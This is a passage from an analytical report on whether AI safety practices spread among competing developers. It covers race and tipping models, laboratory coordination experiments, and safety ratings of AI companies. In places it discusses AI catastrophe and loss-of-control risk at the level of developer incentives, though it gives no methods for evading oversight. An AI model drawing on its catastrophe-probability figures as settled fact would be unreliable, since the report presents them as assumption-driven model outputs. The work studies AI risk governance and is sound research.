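In the basic model, the only drawback of restraint is a loss of competitive strength. Polborn also considers a version in which pushing further costs money, as a larger training run does. Players who value the prize much less than the player who values it most may then stay behind, and a high enough cost prevents the outcome in which everybody goes to the maximum. But testing and security also cost money, which a careless company saves, and this would make recklessness more attractive.

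The model has no customers, courts or suppliers who could punish a reckless player. Suppose that a player who went past an agreed level might lose access to the prize because buyers refused the product or a government blocked it. With two players, a 50% chance of exclusion would remove any gain from overtaking, however decisive a lead was, because a player who stays level already wins half the time. With ten players, the chance might have to be as high as 90%. The threat of exclusion could deter a reckless player without changing what it wants, as long as the other developers or whoever controls the prize can enforce it.

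The result that everyone ends up equally reckless also depends on all players sharing a single threshold. If each developer's system could fail separately, as under the adding-up rule, a careful company that loosened its limits would add a danger of its own, which would give it a reason to stay behind its rivals. Developers differ in their safety practices, which suggests that at least one of Polborn's assumptions doesn't hold for AI, or that the race hasn't yet reached its equilibrium.

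### When a few careful developers can tip the rest

In Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's 2003 theory of interdependent security, by contrast, precaution by some can encourage precaution by others. Their best-known example is airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still carry a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The more other airlines screen, the more an airline gains from its own screening, so precaution can spread from one airline to the next.

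In an example with invented numbers, two companies each choose whether to take a precaution. A company that skips it has a 20% chance of a disaster that loses it 100, and a 50% chance of inflicting the same loss on the other company. A company can suffer the loss only once, so if both skip the precaution, each expects to lose 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60. The table compares a company's expected loss with and without the precaution.

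| Cost of the precaution | Neighbour careless: with / without | Neighbour careful: with / without | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 / 60 | 5 / 20 | Takes the precaution regardless |
| 15 | 65 / 60 | 15 / 20 | Takes it only if the neighbour does |
| 25 | 75 / 60 | 25 / 20 | Never takes it |
| 15, and a careless company takes 10 in sales from a careful one | 75 / 60 | 15 / 10 | Never takes it |

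Tipping works in the second row. If the neighbour has a cost of 5, it takes the precaution whatever the other company does, and that company, with a cost of 15, then follows. Tipping fails in the third row because the precaution costs the company more than avoiding its own disaster is worth. It fails in the last row because of competition: the company would otherwise follow a careful neighbour, but it can win customers from that neighbour by skipping the precaution.

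With more companies, one company's adoption of a precaution can lead the others to adopt it too. Suppose ten companies each have the same 20% chance of causing their own disaster, which would cost them 100, and each careless company now has a 20% chance of passing a disaster on to each of the others. A company will pay at most 2.7 for the precaution if the other nine are careless, and this limit rises with each one that becomes careful, up to 20 when all nine are. If the precaution costs the ten companies 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 18, the company with the lowest cost adopts it on its own, which makes it worthwhile for the next, and so on to the last. If the lowest cost were 3 instead of 2, no company would adopt it. A cheaper safety method at a single company could therefore change the behaviour of all ten, which is close to what Karnofsky hopes to achieve by making measures practical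 in-house.

The chain stops at any company for which the precaution isn't worth taking even when the other companies are careful. A developer that thinks its own chance of disaster is 5%, not 20%, will never pay more than 5 for the precaution. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger is therefore the hardest to tip, because other companies' good behaviour won't change its estimate.

Influence may also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races among 100 to about 1,000 developers, each of whom either always or never follows safety precautions. Safe developers give up some payoff in every round, while unsafe ones move s times as fast but may be found out or suffer a disaster. Strategies with higher payoffs spread among connected players. When every developer competes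 with all the others, unsafe development takes over at some levels of disaster risk where safety would be better for the group. For a race to a near prize with s = 1.5, this happens at risks between 33% and 78%.

Arranging the players on a regular grid hardly changed this. Unsafe behaviour fell markedly in a network where a few players have very many connections and most have few, and it fell further when the players' competitors also competed with one another. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that intervening with a well-chosen minority could influence the whole population. It isn't clear that this carries over to catastrophes. In their model a disaster takes away only the gains of those who took the risk and doesn't harm safe players, whereas in Polborn's race it kills everyone. The frontier also has far fewer than a hundred developers.

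Tipping and racing models can each apply to different precautions. The second row of the table seems to fit better when a measure is cheap and hardly affects performance, such as better protection of stored model weights. Delaying a release for months gives rivals a chance to gain an advantage, which resembles the last row.

### Helping the more careful developer

If care doesn't spread well on its own, an outsider might try to help the more careful developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a version of this in which a government or chip supplier makes computing power (compute) cheaper for some developers than for others.

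Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If Xₚ is the compute for performance and Xₛ the compute for safety, then

performance: p = B · Xₚᵇ
safety: s = A · Xₛᵃ · p^(−θ).

B and A measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and the exponents b and a determine how fast results grow with compute. The variable s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one. The last factor represents the trade-off between safety and performance. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and the larger θ is, the more safety a developer loses by improving performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster imposes a loss on every developer.

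The trade-off determines whether cheap compute is good or bad for safety. Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19%. If θ is 2, they get about 29% worse, because the added performance makes the system harder to control by more than the extra safety work can offset. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if θ exceeds a/b and less safe if it doesn't.

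They also consider developers who differ in how seriously they take safety, and they measure this in two ways. One is by what the developers believe about how hard safety is. A safety-conscious developer thinks A is low, so that safety takes a lot of work. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the developers' beliefs differ enough, it is better to subsidise the one who thinks safety is hard. If their beliefs differ only modestly, subsidising that developer can make a disaster more likely than subsidising its less worried rival would. When every developer can cause a disaster separately, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the safety-conscious developer is the better one to subsidise.

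The other measure is how much a developer thinks it would lose in a disaster. On this measure, it is better to subsidise the developer that cares less, for many values of the model's parameters. A careless developer that falls behind cuts safety to catch up. Subsidising its careful rival therefore puts the careless developer under more pressure, and the careful one may not add enough safety to compensate. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, it can relax a little, while the careful rival, now behind, gives up less safety to compete than the careless one would.

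A sufficiently large subsidy to either one makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn against using such extreme cases to draw conclusions about modest subsidies. They solved the model numerically at many test points and regard their claims as robust observations, not proofs. Every developer in the model values winning, and one that cared only about safety would behave differently.

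They did not study the publication of safety methods, so applying their model to it is an inference. A cheaper method is like a higher A or a lower θ. If every developer adopts one that lowers θ from 1.2 to 0.8 in the example with equal exponents, falling compute prices make disaster less likely instead of more likely. Widespread adoption would then have a large benefit, which would grow as compute got cheaper.

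If only the more careful developers adopt the method, it frees some of their compute, and they may spend part of it on performance. The method then works somewhat like a subsidy to them, with the same danger that a careless rival responds by cutting corners. Average care could rise while the least careful developers became even less careful. The comparison with a subsidy isn't exact, because a developer can use cheap chips entirely for performance but can't use a safety method that way. The model most clearly supports methods that reduce performance so little that the least careful developers might adopt them too.

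### Risk compensation

Even developers who adopt a safety method may use it to go faster. This is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a precaution has made an activity safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. The effect can cancel some, all, or more than all of a precaution's benefit, and the models differ on which to expect.

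In Polborn's worked example, players respond to a safer method by taking enough extra risk to cancel its whole benefit. The chance of catastrophe is γ · x, where x is the strength players choose and γ is the danger of each unit of x. Polborn points out that the equilibrium chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on γ, so if a new safety method halves γ for everyone, the players double x and face the same risk as before. They gain nothing by all becoming twice as strong, because only relative strength matters for winning, but a player who held back alone would fall behind. The method does reduce risk once players reach the maximum x, because they can't raise x further to compensate. The full cancellation also depends on risk rising linearly with x.

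Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that AI safety measures may cause harm by delaying failure. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a bone. Similarly, if some AI failure is bound to happen, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then measures that postpone the first failure make it worse.

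The argument is weak against precautions that don't make the activity more dangerous later, which is why Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments and aircraft checklists. For AI, it depends mainly on the premise that failure is certain. A method that halves the chance of a failure ever happening does net harm only if it more than doubles the expected damage from one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than danger grows, because preventing all damage requires precision that causing damage does not. But many published methods would not have to be perfect to be worth having if they reduced the chance of a catastrophe until better ones arrived.

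By their argument, spreading partial safety methods could have a downside, because a method that prevents small accidents but not large ones would remove the warnings that near misses provide.

### Models in which safety knowledge reduces the hazard

Gan's models from late 2026 put a figure on compensation. They follow AI development over a "takeoff period", from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard, or the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would strike, is

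[h(C) + k(C) · speed] · e^(−S).

C is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge accumulated from research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls the first term "state risk", the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and the second term "step risk", the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor. A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Because the danger rises with capability, knowledge protects more when it is gained early, but it never brings the hazard to zero.

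In Gan's model of racing labs, three companies at full speed complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan repeats some of the calculations with 25% instead. If all three labs followed a common rule on how much compute to put into capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The labs in the model don't follow such a rule, because each one counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds but keeps the better chance of winning a commercial prize.

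In Gan's model, making each month of safety research yield 25% more knowledge would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old speed. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance only falls to 66%. Over the range of improvements that Gan tested, racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit of better safety methods therefore remains in the model, even among developers who care about winning. The same holds when the labs do more safety research. If every lab raises its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, and it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan uses these results to assess the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and concludes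 that such audits can lower risk but won't slow the race.

Partial compensation comes from different assumptions about speed. Polborn's players can double x without giving anything up. Gan's labs get diminishing returns from extra research compute, and they can't use more than they have. The number of competitors also has different effects in the two models. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, because each lab's share of the hazard shrinks as the field grows. Polborn's players each bear all the harm from any catastrophe they cause, however many players there are. Gan also considers a case where every new lab adds its own fixed hazard. Each lab may then race less as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, from one lab to five.

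One careful lab also reduces risk in this model. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In Polborn's race, by contrast, a single player who holds back changes nothing.

### If the laggards don't use the knowledge

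Three labs that all learn at the same rate are a favourable case for diffusion, because the factor e^(−S) only reduces the hazard of a developer that has the knowledge and uses it. In an invented example, two developers each contribute a total hazard of 0.5 over some period, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If both apply a year's worth of safety knowledge (S = 1), the chance falls to 31%. If only one does, it falls to 50%, and further knowledge at that developer cannot bring it below 39%, the chance that the other developer alone causes a catastrophe.

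*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a fuller version with two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and builds safety knowledge half as fast. The table gives the chance of catastrophe if both countries complete the takeoff, under three leader policies and three assumptions about the follower.

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower learns half as fast, but adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
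|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for as long as it can keep its lead, and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Develops slowly, with 25% of compute on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

When the leader races, it produces little safety knowledge, so it hardly matters whether the follower uses it. When the leader slows down and invests heavily in safety, the risk is 90% or 35%, depending on how the follower responds. So the value of producing safety knowledge depends on whether laggards use it, and the value of getting them to use it depends on how much there is. The sceptics are right about the first column, where a great deal of care by the leader lowers the risk by only nine percentage points. But a laggard that picks up only half of what the leader learns would remove most of the remaining risk, without having to become as careful as the leader.

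The numbers use the starting assumptions of the same worked example, and they are much lower if the leader's arrival ends the danger from the follower, for instance through some defensive intervention. In that case, a leader that pauses for 12 months and then finishes first would face a 29% chance of catastrophe, compared with 94% if the follower carries on. Yudkowsky's hope for a careful developer depends on the assumption that the leader can end this danger, but the model can't show whether an intervention that would do so is possible.

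Knowledge about capabilities spreads by the same routes as knowledge about safety. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries. Gan derives this share from assumptions about how long catching up would take. Halving the flow of knowledge to the follower would let the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. If the leader's arrival then also ended the danger from the follower, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%. A safety method that also makes models more capable could therefore harm as well as help, because a follower might copy only the part that speeds up its progress.

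## Laboratory experiments on coordination, norms and racing

Whether a laggard adopts any of a leader's safety practices depends on how people behave, which the models above only assume. Economists and sociologists have paid volunteers to play games with a similar structure. One recent experiment imitates an AI race. Older ones study how groups behave when the lowest contribution decides everyone's result, and how a minority can change a convention.

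### Racing against a rival

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see the rival's last choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not know in advance when it would end.

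Choosing Unsafe earned more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner could then suffer a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no setback.

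Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even at 90%. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who doesn't react, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 units.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both conditions. In a 10% condition, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the first two, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the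 time.

These figures give a rough measure of risk compensation. Cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% would have lowered a winner's average chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% if people had played the same way. They played Unsafe a little more, so it fell to 6.4%, and the extra risk-taking cancelled only about 3% of the gain. In Gan's model of racing labs, it cancelled between 26% and 34%. The comparison understates the participants' tendency to compensate, because they had only two options and so little room to do it. The groups also differed because the researchers ran the three conditions at different times, and 69% of the people in the 10% condition were South African, against 23% in the 60% condition.

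After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression that included the players' previous choices and positions, a rival's Unsafe choice was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an Unsafe reply, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. This association held up in every version of their main analysis. It was weaker in their preplanned regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as causal.

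The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of position was slightly in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression without these interactions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because doing so had put them ahead. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe, since a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by it and earned more in every round.

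The imitation result is moderately encouraging for the spread of safety practice. A company that becomes more careful may lead its rivals to take somewhat more care, including rivals that never read its methods, provided that they can see what it is doing. But rivals may copy carelessness in the same way, and the first move matters. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players with simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two copiers who start with the same choice keep making it. In their reference case, the copiers who started with Safe did best only when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, those who started with Unsafe and then copied did best, and at 10%, those who always chose Unsafe did. The version of the model that best fitted the real participants needed much more randomness, so these strategies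 describe tendencies at most.

### When the lowest contribution counts

Hirshleifer expected the landowners in his sea-wall example to settle on the best of the possible matching heights. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this kind of situation with a game that many later researchers have reused. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7 and earns 60 points, plus 20 for each level of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 for each level of their own effort. If all choose 7, each earns 130. If all choose 1, each earns 70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10.

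Pairs often reached the best outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 quickly sank to the worst. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that many later experiments found the same split between very small groups and larger ones. Nobody in these games gains from a low outcome. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what the others will do.

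Group size matters so much because a player who chooses 7 needs everyone else to do the same. If the other players will each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is the better bet only when the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, a player needs to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. With fifteen others who choose independently, the player needs to be over 95% confident in each of them. A large group can therefore collapse to low effort even when almost everyone in it is willing to choose 7. Players here give up because their effort would be wasted, whereas careful players in Polborn's race match the most reckless one because they would otherwise lose the prize.

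Riedl and colleagues cite attempts to prevent the collapse, in which communication and leadership reliably helped only in very small groups. A 2006 experiment by R. A. Weber started with a small group and added players slowly, which kept groups of up to nine above the worst outcome but rarely at the best one. If this carries over to AI companies, it favours establishing a safety norm among a few developers before inviting others in.

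### Choosing partners

Riedl and colleagues ran the same game at Maastricht University for 30 rounds, in groups of 8 and of 24. In some groups, everybody played with everybody. In others, players chose their partners in every round, and two people played together only if both wanted to. A player's result then depended on the lowest effort among that player's partners. Earnings grew in proportion to the number of partners, so turning people away could reduce a player's earnings. Their benchmark theory predicted that the choice of partners would make no difference and that every group would end up at the lowest effort.

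| Average over 30 rounds | Fixed groups: average effort | Fixed groups: lowest effort | Partner choice: average effort | Partner choice: lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| Groups of 24 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 6.83 | 5.41 |

Without partner choice, four of the eight smaller groups soon approached the lowest effort, although three sustained the highest for a while. In all three larger groups, at least one person chose the lowest effort in every round. With partner choice, everyone in nine of the ten smaller groups chose the highest effort, 7, within ten rounds, and everyone in two of the three larger groups chose it from round 10 on. There were only three larger groups in each condition, but the difference between the conditions was large.

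The players produced this by excluding low contributors. In the groups of eight, players almost never refused somebody who had contributed at least as much as they had (0.6% of the time), but they refused the lowest contributor among their partners 38.5% of the time. They lost money in the short run in just over half the cases in which they dropped a partner. About 72% of the lowest contributors raised their effort after a refusal, and about 90% kept asking the person who had refused them to play. Because almost every low contributor was refused by somebody, Riedl and colleagues had too few cases without a refusal to test whether refusal itself caused the improvement. The comparison between groups with and without partner choice doesn't depend on that test.

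Exclusion was temporary in nearly all cases. In the large groups, the share of possible pairs that actually played together fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, then recovered and stayed above 97% from the eleventh. An observer late in the game would have seen full cooperation and no punishment, even though the threat of exclusion probably still kept the group cooperating.

For AI, the result supports the argument that a norm can reach unwilling developers through the people they deal with. Customers, investors and suppliers of computing power could refuse a developer that skips basic precautions, and it might improve to win them back. But players in the experiment who excluded a low contributor also escaped the effects of that person's low effort, whereas a company that refuses to do business with a careless rival is still exposed to a pandemic that the rival's model helps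 to cause. Exclusion among developers would therefore have to work entirely by changing the careless developer's behaviour or limiting its resources. The published version of the study, *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2016), offers some hope that exclusion can change behaviour, since partner choice improved results even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player.

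### Tipping a convention

The partner-choice groups began with a majority willing to make the highest effort, but a safety norm may start with far fewer supporters. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a determined minority has to be before everyone else follows it. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed them the same picture of a face. Both typed a name for it, and each gained 10 cents if the names matched or lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name.

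Then confederates working for the researchers started using a different name and stuck to it. Participants could not tell them from anyone else. The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the largest share being 21%. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name in the final round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, a majority adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the attempt succeeded in the group with one more confederate and failed in the other.

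Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a simple model in which people use whichever name they encountered most often in their last twelve or so interactions. If 15% of people use the new name, the chance that someone encounters it in most of twelve interactions is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1 in 70. People who switch then expose others to the new name, and once the minority is large enough, people switch to it faster than they switch back. In large simulated populations, the minority must be about 24% for this to happen.

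Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to be universal. In their simulations, changing a convention took a minority of about 40% when people remembered a hundred encounters. The threshold also depends on preferences. The experiment used names that nobody had a reason to prefer, but in simulations where people gained twice as much from matching on the new convention as on the old one, a minority of less than 10% could establish it. This suggests that if a careful practice is more burdensome than a careless one, a small minority of careless developers could undo a careful convention more easily than a careful minority could establish it.

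Players in the naming game also had nothing to gain by using a different name from everyone else. Some safety practices are similar, such as common formats for test results or shared definitions of dangerous capabilities, because a company that uses its own format makes its results harder to compare. Expensive precautions are different because a developer may gain most by skipping them while its rivals comply. The tipping model of interdependent security fits these precautions better, since it includes companies that hold out because the cost is too high for them.

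Even a successful minority may not change everyone. In the groups where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants had adopted the new name by the end of the experiment. The rest might have adopted it with more time. Adoption by 72% of developers could do a lot to reduce accidents that follow the adding-up rule, but very little to prevent misuse, where an attacker needs only one capable and unprotected model.

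### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in all of these games were small. The racing players received £2 for taking part and at most £5 more, and the Maastricht students in groups of eight earned an average of €14.76. Larger stakes could make behaviour more or less careful, because a company has more to lose from a disaster and more to gain from winning. The participants were students and online volunteers who decided alone, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and investors. Unlike the participants, companies can also negotiate, sign contracts and conceal what they are doing. The racing players saw exactly what their rival had just chosen, and the Maastricht students could look up everyone's past effort. Developers know much less about one another's carefulness, which probably weakens both imitation and exclusion.

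In the race, a risk could harm only the player who took it. A Safe player could lose the race to an Unsafe one but could not lose earnings because of the Unsafe player's setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore could not observe whether people avoid risks to protect others, or whether they stop taking precautions once a rival endangers them anyway, as Polborn's model predicts.

Mistakes in the laboratory were also cheap and easy to repair. The partner-choice groups learned from several bad rounds, each of which cost a player at most €0.65. In the first round of the large groups with partner choice, 5 of the 72 players chose the lowest effort. They could raise their effort in later rounds, but a developer whose first serious failure is a catastrophe would not have that chance.

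None of the designs included people who had decided in advance to reject the norm. The only committed participants were Centola's confederates, who were committed to the new name rather than the old one. The closest case arose by accident in one of the Maastricht groups of 24, where one player kept returning to low effort. The others became increasingly reluctant to play with this person, who received an average of 5 offers to play per round out of a possible 23, while the rest received 21. Some eventually refused for good. Refusing protected them but never made the player conform.

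## Ratings and tests of AI developers

To refuse to deal with careless AI developers, people first have to find out which ones are careless. Some organisations rate companies on their documents and their answers to questions, and others test how the companies' models behave.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned the letters into numbers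 (4 for an A, 0 for an F) and averaged them, first within each domain and then across domains.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored above 2. Meta came fourth with 1.32, which was 0.69 points below third place and the widest gap between neighbours in the ranking. The other five companies scored under 0.9. The scores look more like two clusters than a bell curve, although nine companies are too few to be sure.

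The top companies have a much smaller lead in "existential safety", the domain closest to the subject of this report. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems and its research on extreme risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. In governance, the grades run from B to F. Much of the gap between the careful and careless companies therefore comes from matters such as whistleblowing policies and disclosure, which may affect catastrophic risk only indirectly.

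### Scores over time

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence collected until November 2025, also includes eight of the nine companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
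| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

For these eight developers, the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39 and the lowest from 0.98 to 0.47, while the standard deviation rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The three leaders' scores barely changed, so nearly all of the change came from the other five. OpenAI's letter grade dropped from C+ to C only because its score was close to the boundary.

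Some of the decline may come from how the institute made the index. It added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, but both are in the "current harms" domain. xAI had an F in that domain in both editions, so the new indicators cannot have caused the fall in its overall score. DeepSeek's grade there dropped from D+ to D−, which accounts for only about 0.1 of the 0.55 points it lost overall.

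The panel also changed, as two of its eight members left and one joined. Six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, got a lower grade for risk assessment, which suggests that the reviewers had become stricter or expected more of stronger models. Answering the survey also affects the score, partly because one indicator records whether a company answered. Meta answered for the first time in summer 2026, and its score rose. xAI had answered before but did not this time, and its score fell.

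I would not draw conclusions from a change of a tenth of a point. The changes at xAI, DeepSeek and Meta are larger and appear in several domains, so they probably reflect a real difference, if only in how much these companies disclose. Meta improved most on its safety framework and information sharing. The institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta may have been responding more to the law than to its competitors' example.

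The average understates how much the change could matter for catastrophic risk. Suppose that all eight companies were equally capable and that the scores were units of care in the earlier example, where a developer at 0 has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and each unit cuts that chance tenfold. The sum of their risks would have doubled, from 4.4% to 8.9%. xAI and DeepSeek would account for 5.6 percentage points of the new total, and the three leaders together for less than 0.2. If each point only halved the chance, the total would have risen by about a sixth. Nobody knows how scores translate into risk, but on any conversion of this kind the companies at the bottom matter more than the small changes at the top.

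The lowest scores can also rise. In the earlier, summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 0.37 and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored 0.62. Among the seven companies in all three editions, the lowest score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, while the average rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. Both changed little over the whole year. The institute used fewer indicators in the summer 2025 edition, so comparisons with it are weaker than the one between the later winter and summer editions.

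In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release on the winter scores, Cumming (2025) announced a "clear and growing divide" between top performers and stragglers. But in the overall scores, the gap between the average of the top three companies and the average of the other four long-rated companies had narrowed slightly, from 1.35 to 1.25. Six months later it had widened to 1.49.

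### Disclosure is not carefulness

A Stanford University rating measures only what companies disclose, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford, 2025). Stanford revised its criteria between the two ratings, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The four companies it rated for the first time, which included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all ranked in the bottom half.

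The two ratings differ on OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute ranks it second of nine, but it is second to last among the six companies that Stanford has scored every year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores the five developers of open-weight models higher than the eight developers of closed ones, overall and in every domain. A developer that publishes its model's weights has less to hide about how it built the model. But it can no longer recall the model or monitor how people use it, so a company can be more transparent and less careful at once.

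### What companies could copy from one another

SaferAI, a research non-profit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management. The best framework met 35% of the standard, the worst 8% and the median 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 52% if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve already had.

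That figure is a rough measure of how much companies could improve by copying each other. The median company could nearly triple its score without inventing anything. Even the leader could gain 17 points by copying companies that score below it overall, because the best practices are scattered among the twelve. Methods can therefore spread in several directions, not only from one careful leader to the rest, as is usually assumed. Copying could not earn the remaining 48 points, which require practices that no company has yet written down.

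The scores measure documents, so a company could raise its score considerably by writing a better one. SaferAI's sample also leaves out companies that have no framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral among these, so the 8% is the lower end for the companies SaferAI rated, not for the industry. The two ratings also aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, although its reviewers did the scoring themselves.

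### Safety results from Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, counted how often Chinese companies publish safety test results. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. For 31 of them (3.6%), it found a published result that it could match to the specific model, such as a test of harmful output, resistance to attack or dangerous capabilities. Only nine had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 fit neither group.

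It did not count general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

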